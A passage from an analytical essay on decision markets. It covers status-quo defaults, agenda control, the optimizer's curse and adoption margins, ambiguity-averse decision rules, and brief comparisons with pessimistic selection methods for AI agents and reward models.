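People can admit that the status quo is not ideal and still defend it as the default because of the cost of changing it. Bostrom and Ord give the example of the metric system, which few people doubt is better than American units but which might cost too much to introduce. They reply that such costs are easy to overstate and occur only once, while the benefits of a good change can be permanent.

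A decision market can weigh a reform's transition losses against its later gains if its contracts cover a long enough period. Suppose a reform lowers the index by 2 points in its first year and raises it by 0.5 points in each later year. A market on the index after one year would reject the reform, and a market on the index in year ten would leave out the initial loss. A market on the ten-year average would show a gain of 0.25 points. Once traders have included the transition losses in their forecasts, requiring a larger forecast gain to allow for those losses would count them twice.

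People's settled expectations are a better argument for an additional default. A nurse may have accepted low pay for thirty years because the government promised a pension. If the government then cut the pension, the index could record the lost income, but it would probably not reflect the wrong of breaking the promise.

Risk is a weaker argument for keeping the status quo, because a change can also turn out better than expected. Bostrom and Ord think uncertainty favours the status quo only if the expected losses from a change outweigh the expected gains. Under the economist Truman Bewley's inertia rule, however, decision-makers keep the status quo unless a change looks better on every probability estimate they take seriously.

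These arguments give little support to keeping an unjust law. Suppose a law bars a minority from owning land in certain districts, and the index measures only total output. Repeal might barely change output, so it would fail a test that required a clear gain. Here the values that the index omits are reasons to repeal the law. The law's survival is poor evidence that people find it tolerable, because its victims had little power to change it. Cohen's bias doesn't help either, since it covers only things that have value. A defender of the default could reply that courts should strike down such laws under constitutional guarantees, without consulting a market. That is a good answer if courts apply the guarantees to old laws as well as to new proposals.

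### How a bad default helps the proposer

A bad status quo also gives power to whoever controls the alternatives. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) study an official who wants to maximize spending and can make voters a single take-it-or-leave-it offer.

Put spending on a line from 0 to 100. The median voter wants 50 and dislikes overspending as much as underspending. If the default is 40, the voter will accept up to 60, which is equally far from 50. If the default is 20, the voter will accept 80, and if it is zero, 100. For any default q below 50, the official can get

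2 × 50 − q.

If the default is 50 or more, no increase can win a majority. Romer and Rosenthal apply the same reasoning to a worn-out bridge. Voters will agree to spend more on a replacement when the old bridge is in worse condition, although the best size for the new bridge doesn't depend on the old one's condition.

An index can take the voter's place. Suppose the index is highest when spending is 50 and falls by one point for each unit above or below that. If the default is 20, a proposal to spend 79 would raise the index by one point, so it would pass a rule that simply compares accurate forecasts for the proposal and the default. It would pass even though spending 50 would raise the index by 30 points.

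Oregon's school budgets provide some evidence. Before 1987, a district whose voters rejected its proposed levy often fell back to very low or zero spending. From 1987 to 1990, such a district could still spend at least as many dollars as the year before. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter?* that this change sharply limited officials' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback. In 1978 Romer and Rosenthal had similarly warned that resetting federal programmes to zero for periodic review could strengthen the agencies that ran them.

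These results depend on one person or agency controlling the proposals. Under Hanson's rules anyone can pay the fee to make a proposal, so after one proposer won approval for 79, a rival could propose 50 and win easily. Competition matters even more if a proposer can threaten to make the default worse.

Even a good default may not help for long when one person controls the proposals. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) models a single agenda setter who can make a series of proposals, adapting each to the result of the last vote. The voters are sophisticated, and the setter cannot make binding promises about later proposals. In settings such as dividing money among groups, the setter still gets their favourite outcome in every equilibrium, whatever the original default.

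## Requiring a minimum predicted gain

Impressive forecasts tend to disappoint, which is the usual argument for an adoption margin. But exaggeration alone does not justify a margin, because a forecast can be twice as high as it should be and still have the right sign.

### The optimizer's curse

Suppose a city receives 20 proposals that fit the earlier numerical model, in which true effects on the index and market errors each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 point. Each predicted gain is the sum of the two, so predicted gains have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41 points. The highest of 20 draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the proposal with the highest predicted gain has an average predicted gain of 2.6 points. Because true effects and errors contribute equally to the spread of predictions, half of that gain is error on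 average, and the city gets only 1.3 points.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that this happens even if no individual estimate is biased. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, reprints their examples and gives a short proof. Let A be the option with the highest estimate V, and B the option with the highest true value m. Then

V(A) − m(A) ≥ V(A) − m(B) ≥ V(B) − m(B).

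The first step holds because no option is truly better than B, and the second because no option has a higher estimate than A. If the estimates are unbiased, the error for B averages zero, so the error for A averages at least zero.

If three options are all worth zero, the winner's estimate is too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the error. With ten options, the average is 1.54. The curse is weaker when the options differ in value. If three options are worth −1, 0 and 1, and errors have a standard deviation of 1, the best option wins 73% of the time and the winner's estimate is too high by an average of 0.54. The original paper gave 0.22 for this case, but Smith and Winkler (2007) traced the low figure to a mistake in their simulation in a published correction.

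Errors that all the options share do less damage because they don't affect the ranking, but they can still affect whether a proposal meets the minimum predicted gain. If a city compares every proposal with one status-quo price, and that price is a point too low, every proposal's predicted gain is a point too high.

The curse also affects a rule like Hanson's, which adopts every proposal that passes. Of 100 proposals in the model, about 50 have a positive predicted gain. Their predicted gains total 56 points, but their true gains total 28.

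### Deriving the best margin

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what the decision-maker knew beforehand. Let g be the predicted gain, μ the average true effect of all proposals, and

w = effect variance ÷ (effect variance + error variance).

If effects and errors are normally distributed and independent, the expected true gain is

E(m | g) = w × g + (1 − w) × μ.

Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it pulls each estimate toward the average. In the model, w is one half and μ is zero, so a predicted gain of 2.6 shrinks to 1.3.

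Now let c be the cost of changing policy, in index points. The government should adopt a proposal if its expected true gain exceeds c. Putting the shrunken estimate into that condition and solving for g gives the best margin:

margin = c + (c − μ) × (error variance ÷ effect variance).

If c and μ are both zero, the best margin is also zero, because shrinking an estimate toward zero does not change its sign. A proposal with a predicted gain of 0.1 points still has an expected true gain of 0.05. A margin is justified only if change is costly or the average proposal does harm.

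The table shows the total gain from 100 proposals, net of any cost of change, if their effects add up. Effects and errors both have a standard deviation of 1 point.

| Margin | No cost, average effect 0 | Cost 0.5, average effect 0 | No cost, average effect −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28.2 | 3.2 | −2.0 |
| 0.5 | 26.5 | 8.4 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 22.0 | 10.0 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 10.4 | 6.4 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 0.3 |

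The formula gives a best margin of 0 for the first case and 1 for the other two. In the last case, adopting every proposal with a positive forecast leaves a government worse off than adopting nothing.

The distinction between estimating well and choosing well also matters to companies that compare versions of a product. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) defines regret as the gap between the true value of the best option and that of the chosen one. Regret therefore depends only on which option is chosen, not on how accurately its value is estimated. In the paper's simulations, uncorrected estimates produced the lowest regret whenever the options differed. Correction can even leave a company that already has a good default unable to tell whether switching is worth the cost, because it often makes estimates more variable.

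### Are the two premises true?

c should include only the drawbacks of changing policy that the forecasts leave out, such as the effort of studying and administering the new policy, or the wrong of breaking a promise about pensions. It could also include an allowance for omitted values, but a single number won't work if the harm to those values grows with the size of the policy.

It is less clear that the average proposal does harm. Berman and colleagues expect most changes to a well-tuned product to have no effect. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, put the median organisation's success rate at about 10%, and calculate that 22% of its statistically significant results are false positives. Many of the failures may do nothing rather than cause harm. But if most proposals do almost nothing, the variance of true effects is small, and even a modest cost of change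 requires a large margin. With a cost of 0.5 points, halving the standard deviation of true effects from 1 to 0.5 raises the best margin from 1 point to 2.5.

The formula can also give a negative margin. If the average proposal raises the index by 1 point, change costs nothing and the two variances are equal, the government should adopt any proposal with a predicted gain above −1 point. MetaDAO uses a threshold of 3% for outsiders' proposals and −3% for those from a project's own team. The formula would support this difference if teams usually proposed good ideas and outsiders usually proposed bad ones.

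### Does the market already make the correction?

The main objection to all this is that traders who expect exaggeration will trade it away, so a market price is not a raw estimate. For the best of the 20 proposals, they would reduce the gap between the two conditional prices from 2.6 points to 1.3. A government that then shrinks the gap again, or sets a margin as though traders had not shrunk it, corrects for the same exaggeration twice.

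Kessler proves the statistical point behind this objection in *Overcoming the Winner's Curse*, a paper on experiments at Amazon. If the prior beliefs are right, shrunken estimates remain unbiased even among the options that pass a threshold. The shrunken estimate already takes the raw result into account, so knowing that the result passed the threshold adds no information. A corrected gap of 1.3 points therefore means an expected gain of 1.3 points, whether the proposal was the best of 20 or the only one.

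In such a market the best margin is c, the loss from making a change. It doesn't depend on the average quality of proposals, because traders have already allowed for that. In the middle column of the table, c is 0.5 points. Requiring a corrected gap of 0.5 is the same as requiring a raw gap of 1, and gives the maximum of 10.0 points. If the government instead requires a corrected gap of 1, equivalent to a raw gap of 2, the total falls to 6.4. Where the average proposal does harm, the same mistake reduces the total from 2.5 points to 0.3.

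This is a strong objection, but it assumes that traders finish the job. Prices also move because somebody needs cash or places a careless order. Suppose traders correct their own estimates perfectly, but this kind of noise adds an error with a standard deviation of 0.3 points to the gap. The margin formula still works if its error variance is the variance of the leftover noise, 0.09, and its effect variance is the variance of the corrected estimates, 0.5. With a cost of 0.5 points and an average effect of zero, the best margin is

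0.5 + 0.5 × (0.09 ÷ 0.5) = 0.59.

In a busy market, the margin should be only slightly higher than the cost of change. In a thin market, where the leftover noise might have a standard deviation of 1 point, the margin should be 1.5 points.

Leftover noise causes more trouble when there are many proposals. With noise of 0.3 points, the best-looking of 20 proposals is overpriced by about 0.22 points on average, and the best-looking of 200 by about 0.32. Selection only magnifies existing noise, so if prices were fully corrected, the government could pick the best of a million proposals without being disappointed on average.

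A price can also mislead for reasons unrelated to noise, such as decision selection bias, and a margin is a crude remedy for those.

### What companies have found

Internet companies run thousands of A/B tests, in which they show a new feature to a random group of users and compare them with everyone else. No traders correct the raw estimates, so the tests show how large the optimizer's curse can be when nobody allows for it.

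Airbnb, for example, launched features whose tests had shown statistically significant improvements. A company might estimate the combined effect of such features by adding up their measured gains. Lee and Shen (2018), in *Winner's Curse*, studied the bias in this total. According to the summary in *MUSE* (2025), counting only the significant experiments can inflate the overall estimate, and Lee and Shen propose estimators that remove the bias. The total is too high even when each test is fair, because features that got lucky in testing are more likely to be launched than those that were unlucky.

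Kessler estimated the size of the exaggeration using Amazon's 2023 tests. The paper estimated the average and spread of true effects, shrank each result accordingly, and added up the results for the features that met a standard launch rule. The corrected total was 41% of the uncorrected one, with a 95% confidence interval of 39% to 43%. The correction also changed how the 12 product groups compared. One group's measured contribution fell by about 80%, from 0.030 to 0.006 of the uncorrected total, while another's fell from 0.073 to 0.042. Kessler assumed that the tests were independent and that the features did not interact.

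Correction can also make estimates worse if it assumes the wrong distribution of effects. In simulations based on Amazon's tests, Kessler varied the true distribution without adjusting the estimator to match. Shrinkage usually still reduced the bias. It did worse than no correction only when true effects were more than twice as spread out as the company believed, because it then discounted real gains as if they were luck.

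### Rare, very large gains

The margin formula assumes that true effects follow a bell curve, so very large gains hardly ever occur. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *A/B Testing with Fat Tails*, consider what a company should do if most of its gains come from a few huge successes. In an earlier version, *A/B Testing* (2018), they analysed about 1,505 experiments on Microsoft's search engine, Bing. They fitted a Student's t-distribution, which looks like a bell curve but can have fatter tails, and estimated between 1 and 2 degrees of freedom, which means the variance is infinite.

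Setting the effect variance to infinity in the margin formula would reduce the margin to c, as if forecasts needed no correction. This would be a mistake because most small predicted gains would still be noise.

As a simpler example, suppose effects have a standard deviation of one third of a point for 90% of proposals and 3 points for the other 10%. The overall variance is still 1, the average is still 0, and the errors are as before.

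| Predicted gain | Expected true gain, bell curve | Expected true gain, fat tails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 3.5 |

A small predicted gain probably comes from an ordinary proposal and a lucky error. A predicted gain of 4 points is very unlikely to be luck, so it probably comes from one of the rare proposals with large effects that make up the fat tails. If making a change loses 0.5 points, fat tails raise the best margin from 1 to 2.1. If it loses 2 points, they lower the best margin from 4 to 3.2. If it loses nothing and the average effect is zero, the best margin is still zero, because these fat tails are symmetrical.

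Azevedo and colleagues also show that a company should run a few large, accurate tests if the tails are thin, but many small ones if the tails are fat enough (formally, if the third moment is infinite), since even a rough test will reveal a huge success. They conclude that Bing's average test, with about 20 million users, was unnecessarily large. If public policies resemble Bing's features, a city might do better with many lightly traded markets than with a few busy ones, and a high proposal fee would be a mistake.

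But a huge gain is more trustworthy when Bing measures it than when a decision market predicts it. Bing averages over millions of users, so its errors are close to normal and a huge measured gain is probably real. Errors in a market price may not be close to normal, and if they have fat tails while the true effects do not, a huge predicted gain is mostly error, as Kwa and colleagues showed for flawed measures of value. A government that can't tell whether the errors or the true effects have fatter tails shouldn't treat a huge predicted gain as safe just because it far exceeds the margin.

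### Fixed and variable margins

A fixed margin such as MetaDAO's 3% is easy to understand and hard to dispute after the fact, but it is right for only one level of noise. Suppose a change must improve the outcome by 0.5 points to be worth making, the average effect is zero and true effects have a standard deviation of 1. The best margin on raw estimates is then 0.63 in a market whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, and 2.5 in one whose errors have a standard deviation of 2. A fixed margin of 1 would be too strict for the first market and much too lax for the second.

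Many companies launch only changes with statistically significant gains, so their margin grows with uncertainty. At the usual 5% level, a gain must be at least 1.96 times the standard deviation of its error. Discussing Airbnb's work in *Use multilevel modeling to correct for the “winner’s curse”*, Gelman recommended modelling all the experiments together instead, and a commenter asked when a significance filter could be economically rational. According to the margin formula, the filter makes sense only for particular combinations of the cost of change and the average quality of proposals. If the average proposal lowers the index by 1 point, the cost of change is zero and errors have a standard deviation of 2, the best margin is 4 and the filter requires 3.92. If the average effect is zero instead, the best margin is 0 but the filter still requires 3.92. If the average proposal is worth more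 than the cost of change, greater uncertainty can be a reason to lower the margin.

Allowing for uncertainty matters most when proposals compete. Suppose one proposal has a predicted gain of 2 points with an error variance of 1, and its rival has a predicted gain of 1.6 points with an error variance of 0.25. If true effects have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the expected true gains are 1.0 and 1.28, so the rival is better. Simpson (2023), in *A recipe for disappointment*, found similar reversals after correcting the estimated effects of education policies.

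The margin doesn't need to rise just because there are more rival proposals. In the model, a raw predicted gain of 2.6 corresponds to an expected true gain of 1.3 however many rivals there were. The predicted gain of the best of 200 proposals is more exaggerated on average than that of the best of 20, but only because it is higher. The margin should rise, however, if an increase in proposals lowers their average quality.

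A margin gives less protection when the same policy is proposed repeatedly. Suppose a policy would lower the index by 1 point, and each market's forecast of that effect has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The policy has a 2% chance of passing a 1-point margin on the first attempt, but a 37% chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts. The government would have to raise the margin to about 2.05 points to bring the chance back to 2%. Averaging the 20 forecasts would be better, because it would cut the error variance by 95% and also make good policies easier to recognise.

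Setting any variable margin requires estimating the variances and the average effect. Ben-Haim raises the same problem for Smith and Winkler's remedy, asking where the probability distributions come from. Companies can estimate the distributions from past tests, and *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) is a practical guide. Because companies assign treatments at random, they can estimate how large the error in each test is likely to be. A government that adopts a policy never sees what the index would have been without it, so it can't measure the error in the predicted gain directly.

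The government could estimate some of the noise by running two separate markets on the same proposal. If the two predicted gains typically differed by 0.4 points, independent noise in each would have a standard deviation of about 0.28. This estimate would miss any mistake that traders in both markets shared. The government could also look for the margin that would have worked best on past proposals, but that choice is subject to the optimizer's curse as well. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) warns that a rule can appear to do well on past experiments by exploiting noise, then do badly on new ones. More past experiments do not remove this bias if each one is small.

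## Deciding on a pessimistic estimate

A lower-bound rule judges a proposal by a pessimistic estimate of its effect instead of the average estimate. Let g be the predicted gain, s the standard deviation of the uncertainty around it, and k a number that sets how cautious the rule is. The government adopts the proposal if

g − k × s > 0.

If the uncertainty follows a bell curve and k is 1.64, a proposal passes only if its chance of lowering the index is below 5%. Unlike a fixed margin, this rule requires a larger predicted gain from more uncertain proposals. Suppose one proposal has a predicted gain of 2 points with a standard deviation of 0.5, and another has a predicted gain of 3 with a standard deviation of 4. Both pass a fixed margin of 1 point. Their pessimistic estimates are 1.2 and −3.6, so only the first passes the lower-bound rule.

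The rule penalises real uncertainty about how a policy will turn out, as well as noise in the price, so it can forgo large gains. Suppose a government considers 100 proposals, each with an expected gain of 0.3 points and a standard deviation of 0.4. The rule rejects all of them. If their effects are independent and add up, adopting all 100 would raise the index by 30 points on average, with a standard deviation of 4, so a loss is practically impossible. Caution makes more sense if all 100 rely on the same doubtful economic theory, because the standard deviation of the total could then be 40, which gives a 23% chance of a loss.

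Legislators who simply dislike risk could build that into the index, for example by counting every point below 95 twice. Traders' average forecast would then reflect it, and the government could keep comparing averages. A lower bound is easier to defend when nobody trusts the probabilities.

### Where the spread would come from

An ordinary conditional price shows the average outcome traders expect, but not the spread. It would be about $101 whether traders were sure the index would be 101 or thought 81 and 121 equally likely. AI developers have the same difficulty with reward models. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) points out that a standard reward model gives each output a single score, with no principled measure of that score's uncertainty.

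The spread could come from range contracts, which are conditional contracts that each pay a dollar if the index ends up in a stated range. Suppose the prices are $0.05 for an index below 95, $0.30 for 95 to 100, $0.50 for 100 to 105 and $0.15 for anything higher. Traders then put the chance of an index below 95 at 5% and the chance of one below 100 at 35%. Over many adopted policies, the government can check whether the index falls below the 5% bound about one time in twenty.

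The drawback is that the same traders now have to keep eight markets active instead of two, and the bound depends on the cheapest contract, which few people may trade. If a careless order pushed the lowest contract from $0.05 to $0.08, the 5% point would lie below 95, but the contract prices would not show how far below.

The government could also ask several forecasters and use the spread of their answers. But as with two markets on one proposal, the spread would not reflect any mistake they shared, a problem that Hahami and colleagues describe in groups of reward models. Estimates of spread from small groups are also imprecise. For five answers drawn from a normal distribution, the standard error of the estimated variance is about 71% of the variance.

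### Why the bound has to be on the difference

Suppose a policy would leave the index at 96 in a slump and 104 in a boom. Without the policy, the index would be 95 in a slump and 101 in a boom, so the policy is better in both. If a slump and a boom are equally likely, the index averages 100 with the policy and 98 without it, and an ordinary decision market approves the policy. A rule that compares the policy's worst case, 96, with the status quo's average, 98, rejects it.

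Comparing the two worst cases gives the right answer here, since 96 is more than 95. But it would also approve a policy that yields 96 in a slump and 97 in a boom, a gain of 1 point and a loss of 4 respectively. To be cautious about a change, the government has to put the bound on the change itself, which for the original policy is +1 in a slump or +3 in a boom.

Two separate conditional markets do not show that. Even with range contracts, they would show only that the index will be 96 or 104 with the policy and 95 or 101 without it, at even odds. The same prices would fit a second policy that yields 104 in a slump and 96 in a boom, for effects of +9 and −5. Both policies have an average gain of 2 points, because the average of a difference equals the difference between the averages, so an ordinary decision market needs only two prices. But the worst case is +1 for the first policy and −5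 for the second. If the government assumed that the outcomes with and without the policy were unrelated, it would calculate a standard deviation of 5 points for the first policy's effect, when the true figure is 1.

No contract can settle on the difference between the two outcomes, because only one of them happens. The economist Charles Manski calls the outcomes of unrealised policies "logically unobservable" in *Credible Social Planning Under Uncertainty* (2023). Adding a condition partly solves the problem. Four markets could forecast the index with and without the policy, in a slump and in a boom, and would show average gains of 1 and 3 points respectively. The government would have to define a slump by something the policy cannot affect, perhaps the volume of world trade. Even then, the prices would not show how much the effect varies within a slump. Forecasters can estimate the difference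 directly, but nobody can check their estimates afterwards, as they can with range contracts.

### Three rules for disagreement about probabilities

The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they do not. Bewley, in *Knightian Decision Theory*, drops the usual assumption that a decision-maker can rank any two options and adds the inertia rule mentioned earlier. If P is the set of beliefs that a government takes seriously, the government adopts policy N over the status quo Q only if

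E(W | N) > E(W | Q) under every belief in P.

This rule relies on a lower bound for the difference, calculated under the least favourable belief. The slump-and-boom policy passes whatever the probability of a slump. Bewley also argues, in *Knightian Decision Theory and Econometric Inference*, that some standard uses of statistical inference are Knightian in spirit, with a confidence region serving as a set of beliefs. On that reading, a company that launches only features with statistically significant gains follows the inertia rule.

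Maxmin expected utility (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1989) evaluates each option under whichever belief is worst for that option, then picks the option with the best worst-case result. It gives the status quo no special treatment. Suppose the probability of a slump could be anything from 20% to 80%, and a proposed insurance scheme would yield an index of 97 in a slump and 99 in a boom, against 95 and 101 without it. At worst, the expected index is 97.4 with the scheme and 96.2 without it, so maxmin adopts the scheme. Bewley's rule keeps the status quo, because the scheme would lower the expected index by 1.2 points if the probability of a slump were 20%. Any policy that passes Bewley's rule also passes maxmin, but this example shows that the converse is false.

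Manski mostly uses a third rule, minimax regret. Regret is how far a choice falls short of the best available option, and the rule picks the choice whose largest possible regret is smallest.

Suppose three models predict that a proposal will change the index by +4, +2 and −1 points, and all three put the index at 100 without it.

| Rule | Adopting | Keeping the status quo | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
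| Highest average gain, equal weights | 1.67 | 0 | Adopt |
| Bewley's rule (worst predicted gain must exceed 0) | −1 | 0 | Keep |
| Maxmin (highest worst-case index) | 99 | 100 | Keep |
| Minimax regret (lowest maximum regret) | 1 | 4 | Adopt |

Adopting the proposal could lower the index by 1 point, while rejecting it could forgo a gain of 4 points. Maxmin's decision depends on the index levels as well as the differences. If the models put the index at 94, 97 and 101 without the proposal, it would be 98, 99 and 100 with the proposal, and maxmin would adopt it.

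### How much one model can matter

Between two options, minimax regret adopts a policy whenever its largest possible gain exceeds its largest possible loss. The rule therefore adopts a policy if one model predicts a gain of 4 points, even if nine others predict a loss of 3. Using the lower bound has the opposite problem, since it can rule out a policy because one model predicts a tiny loss, even if nine others predict a gain.

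Under minimax regret, adding a third option can also reverse the ranking of the first two. Suppose someone adds a rival proposal, which the same three models rate at −10, −10 and +5. The rival has the highest maximum regret of the three options, at 14. But the best outcome under the third model is now +5, which raises the maximum regret of the original proposal to 6 and that of the status quo only to 5, so the government now keeps the status quo. In *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, Nehring (2009) argues that robust choice depends on context and can legitimately break standard consistency conditions. That may be reasonable for one person with a fixed list of options, but it is awkward in a system where anyone can pay to add a proposal.

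A more basic difficulty with Bewley's rule is that it may lead to general inaction, because almost any act could backfire. *Better difference-making views*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises this objection to caution about the difference an act makes, and adds that such caution privileges a default option. The government would also become more conservative just by consulting more models. If each of 20 independent models has a 10% chance of wrongly predicting that a good policy will do harm, there is an 88% chance that at least one will do so. The government could ignore the most pessimistic 5% or 10% of predictions, but it would have to choose that share before seeing them.

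Hahami and colleagues give a formula that covers the range between the average and the worst case. An imaginary adversary moves probability toward the bad outcomes, and pays a price for each departure from the original probabilities. If t sets that price, the pessimistic value is

−t × ln(average of e^(−gain/t)).

As t grows, the adversary can do less and the value approaches the average; as t nears zero, the value approaches the worst case. For predicted gains of +4, +2 and −1, the value is 1.24 at t = 5, 0.04 at t = 1 and −0.45 at t = 0.5, so a government using this formula would switch from adopting the proposal to rejecting it when t falls below about 0.95. A common shortcut, the average minus the variance divided by 2t, is exact for a bell curve but can be far too pessimistic for other distributions. With these three models and t = 1, it gives −1.5, which is worse than any of them predicts.

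The choice among such rules can matter more than the evidence. Manski studied how much a government should spend on infrastructure, assuming a planner who had seen only the results of existing policy. The planner could reasonably choose a wide range of spending levels depending on the decision rule, and could justify either a small or a large government.

### Adopting part of a policy

Manski often recommends avoiding an all-or-nothing decision in such disagreements. *Adaptive partial policy innovation* (2008) shows that when the best policy is uncertain, the minimax-regret rule always assigns only a fraction of people to the new policy, unless there are large fixed costs or moral objections to treating people differently.

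For the proposal with predictions of +4, +2 and −1, let d be the share of people it covers, and suppose its effect is proportional to d. The regret is 4 × (1 − d) if the optimistic model is right and d if the pessimistic one is. These are equal when d is 80%, which reduces the maximum regret from 1 point under full adoption to 0.8. Partial adoption is possible for a new reading programme, which a city could introduce in 80% of its schools, but not for a bridge.

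The remaining 20% would also show what happens without the programme, if the city assigned schools at random. Under a lower-bound rule, the city would reject the programme and learn nothing, so next year's predictions might be just as far apart. In *Status Quo Deference and Policy Choice under Ambiguity*, Manski identifies this as the drawback to weigh against the benefits of deferring to the status quo, since deference can stop a society from learning the merits of innovations. He examines how voters, or two negotiating parties, could learn by varying how widely they apply a new policy.

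### Pessimism in AI systems

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealised AI agent with many models of the world. It considers only the most probable models, enough to cover a set share of its belief, such as 95%, and chooses the plan with the best worst case among them. If a trusted mentor might do much better, or if every plan has a worst-case value of zero, the agent lets the mentor choose. Cohen and Hutter prove that, under stated conditions, the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and almost stops asking for help.

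The agent is also unlikely to cause something that has never happened before. For each such event, one of its models matches the real world until the event occurs and predicts no reward afterward. Experience before the event therefore can't rule this model out. If the models the agent considers cover enough of its belief to include this one, any plan that causes the event has a worst-case value of zero.

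The probability that the agent causes the event first is at most

(1 − b) ÷ (c × w),

where b is the share of belief it covers, w is its initial belief in the true model, and c is the doomsday model's weight relative to the true one. If w is 10% and c is 1%, keeping the probability below 1% requires covering 99.999% of belief. The proof also assumes that the true world is among the agent's models and that a computer of limited power could detect the event. To rule out a catastrophe altogether, the mentor must not cause it either. The calculation is intractable except with very simple sets of models. The theorem also applies to good events. An agent this pessimistic would probably never be the first to try vaccination unless the mentor did it.

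More recent work applies pessimism to choosing among a language model's answers, which are scored by a learned reward. The usual method, like Wahi's repeated draws, keeps the highest-scoring of N answers. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that the potential loss from errors in the score grows roughly as e × √N, where e is the score's typical error on ordinary answers. If e is 0.05, the potential loss is about 0.1 with four answers and 0.5 with a hundred, leaving out constants.

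Their alternative draws an answer at random, with a probability that rises in proportion to how far its score exceeds a threshold. With the right settings, the loss is at most a constant times e × √C, where C is larger if the language model rarely produces good answers. Drawing more answers does not weaken this guarantee, and no method can improve on it by more than a constant factor in the worst case. But the guarantee is useful only if the score is accurate on typical answers and good answers are not too rare. For a decision market, forecasts would have to be accurate for ordinary policies, and good policies would have to resemble ordinary ones.

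Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, instead subtract a penalty for unfamiliarity from each answer's score. To measure unfamiliarity, they train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical answers. The network makes larger errors on unusual ones. On grade-school mathematics problems, choosing the highest-scoring of 512 answers gave 71.5% accuracy without the penalty and 81.1% with it.

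On a harder set of reasoning problems outside mathematics, the score alone gave 1.7%, the score with the penalty 11.0%, and the penalty alone 22.1%. The score was so misleading that ignoring it and picking the most familiar answer worked better. This is some support for a strong status-quo default where forecasts are very poor, although a language model's familiar answers differ from long-standing laws.

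### Harms that no bound on the index can catch

A lower-bound rule tests only a policy's effect on the index, not its effect on values the index omits. The fertiliser subsidy in the earlier example raised the index by 12 points but caused an expected net harm of 2.4 points. If agronomists can predict crop yields well, the standard deviation of the index gain might be only 0.5 points. The pessimistic estimate is then 11.2, and the subsidy passes easily, although predictable yields do not reduce the harm to the river.

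This limitation is explicit in the proof by Yu and colleagues, which assumes that the true reward depends only on features that the learned reward gets right. All the error then comes from the learned reward giving weight to things that don't matter, whereas an index that leaves out river quality gives no weight to something that does.

The rule may still give some accidental protection, because policies unlike anything a country has tried probably have uncertain effects on the index and may also be the most likely to harm something nobody thought to measure.

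A more direct method is to apply the rule to several versions of the index. Manski notes that a planner's list of possibilities can include different views of what welfare is. Suppose one version ignores the damage to the river, another counts half of it and a third counts all of it. The subsidy's effects are then +12, +4.8 and −2.4, and Bewley's rule rejects it. This works for values that someone has listed but left out of the official index because people disagree about their weight. Manski also points out that decision theory assumes the decision-maker does not contemplate possibilities missing from the list.

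Cohen and Hutter's theorem covers harms that nobody has described, because the agent seriously considers a doomsday model for every new event of the relevant kind. A decision market lacks this protection, since traders would give such models almost no weight. The theorem also would not protect a river that is already polluted and gets slightly worse each year, because that harm has a precedent.

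## How defaults and thresholds change what traders and proposers do

The earlier calculations of the best margin treated the market's errors as fixed, but the size of those errors depends partly on the margin. A higher margin makes adoption less likely, and bets in the adoption market count only if the government adopts the proposal. The threshold also affects what people propose and how they trade to get it approved.

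### High margins and thin markets

Suppose Ana thinks the price in an adoption market is 2% too low, and she considers buying $10,000 of contracts. If the government adopts the proposal and she is right, she gains $200. If it doesn't, she gets her money back after two weeks. At a 50% chance of adoption, her expected profit is $100. At a 5% chance it is only $10, less than the roughly $15 she would earn in those two weeks from a bank account paying 4% a year, so she doesn't buy, and the price stays where it is.

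If Ana can sell her contracts soon after the decision, the smallest error worth correcting is

interest forgone ÷ chance of adoption.

Two weeks' interest at 4% a year is about 0.15%. A trader who gives up that interest, and profits only if the proposal is adopted, needs to find a pricing error of about 0.3% to break even when the chance of adoption is 50%. She needs an error of 3% when the chance is 5%, and 15% when it is 1%. If she also spends $500 studying the proposal and finds a 2% error, she has to bet $50,000 to recover the $500 on average at a 50% chance of adoption, and $500,000 at a 5% chance.

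High margins can therefore reduce trading in the markets they depend on. Prices are noisier in thin markets, so the margin needs to be higher, which makes adoption even less likely. MetaDAO's split deposits help a little, because a trader can use the same money to bet in both the pass and fail markets. But traders who study a proposal mostly learn what will happen if it passes, and they earn nothing from that knowledge if it fails.

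A reply to Vitalik Buterin's *Votes as buy orders*, a plan to combine token voting with futarchy, argues that nobody has a reason to put up money against a proposal that has almost no chance of passing, so some bad proposals will pass. One suggested remedy is a fee of 1% of the money a proposal would hand out. Another is to let anyone bet at 95% odds that a proposal will fail, and to hold a vote only if supporters accept all those bets. Both keep out proposals with little chance of passing, including good but unpopular ones.

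Hanson accepts that people earn little by supporting unlikely proposals, but says that every known political system has a similar problem. Supporters can try their idea on a smaller scale first, or use what they know to profit from proposals that pass. He also expects a market's influence to attract traders. Two well-funded sides would make the market more liquid, and if one side spent much more, speculators could profit by trading against it.

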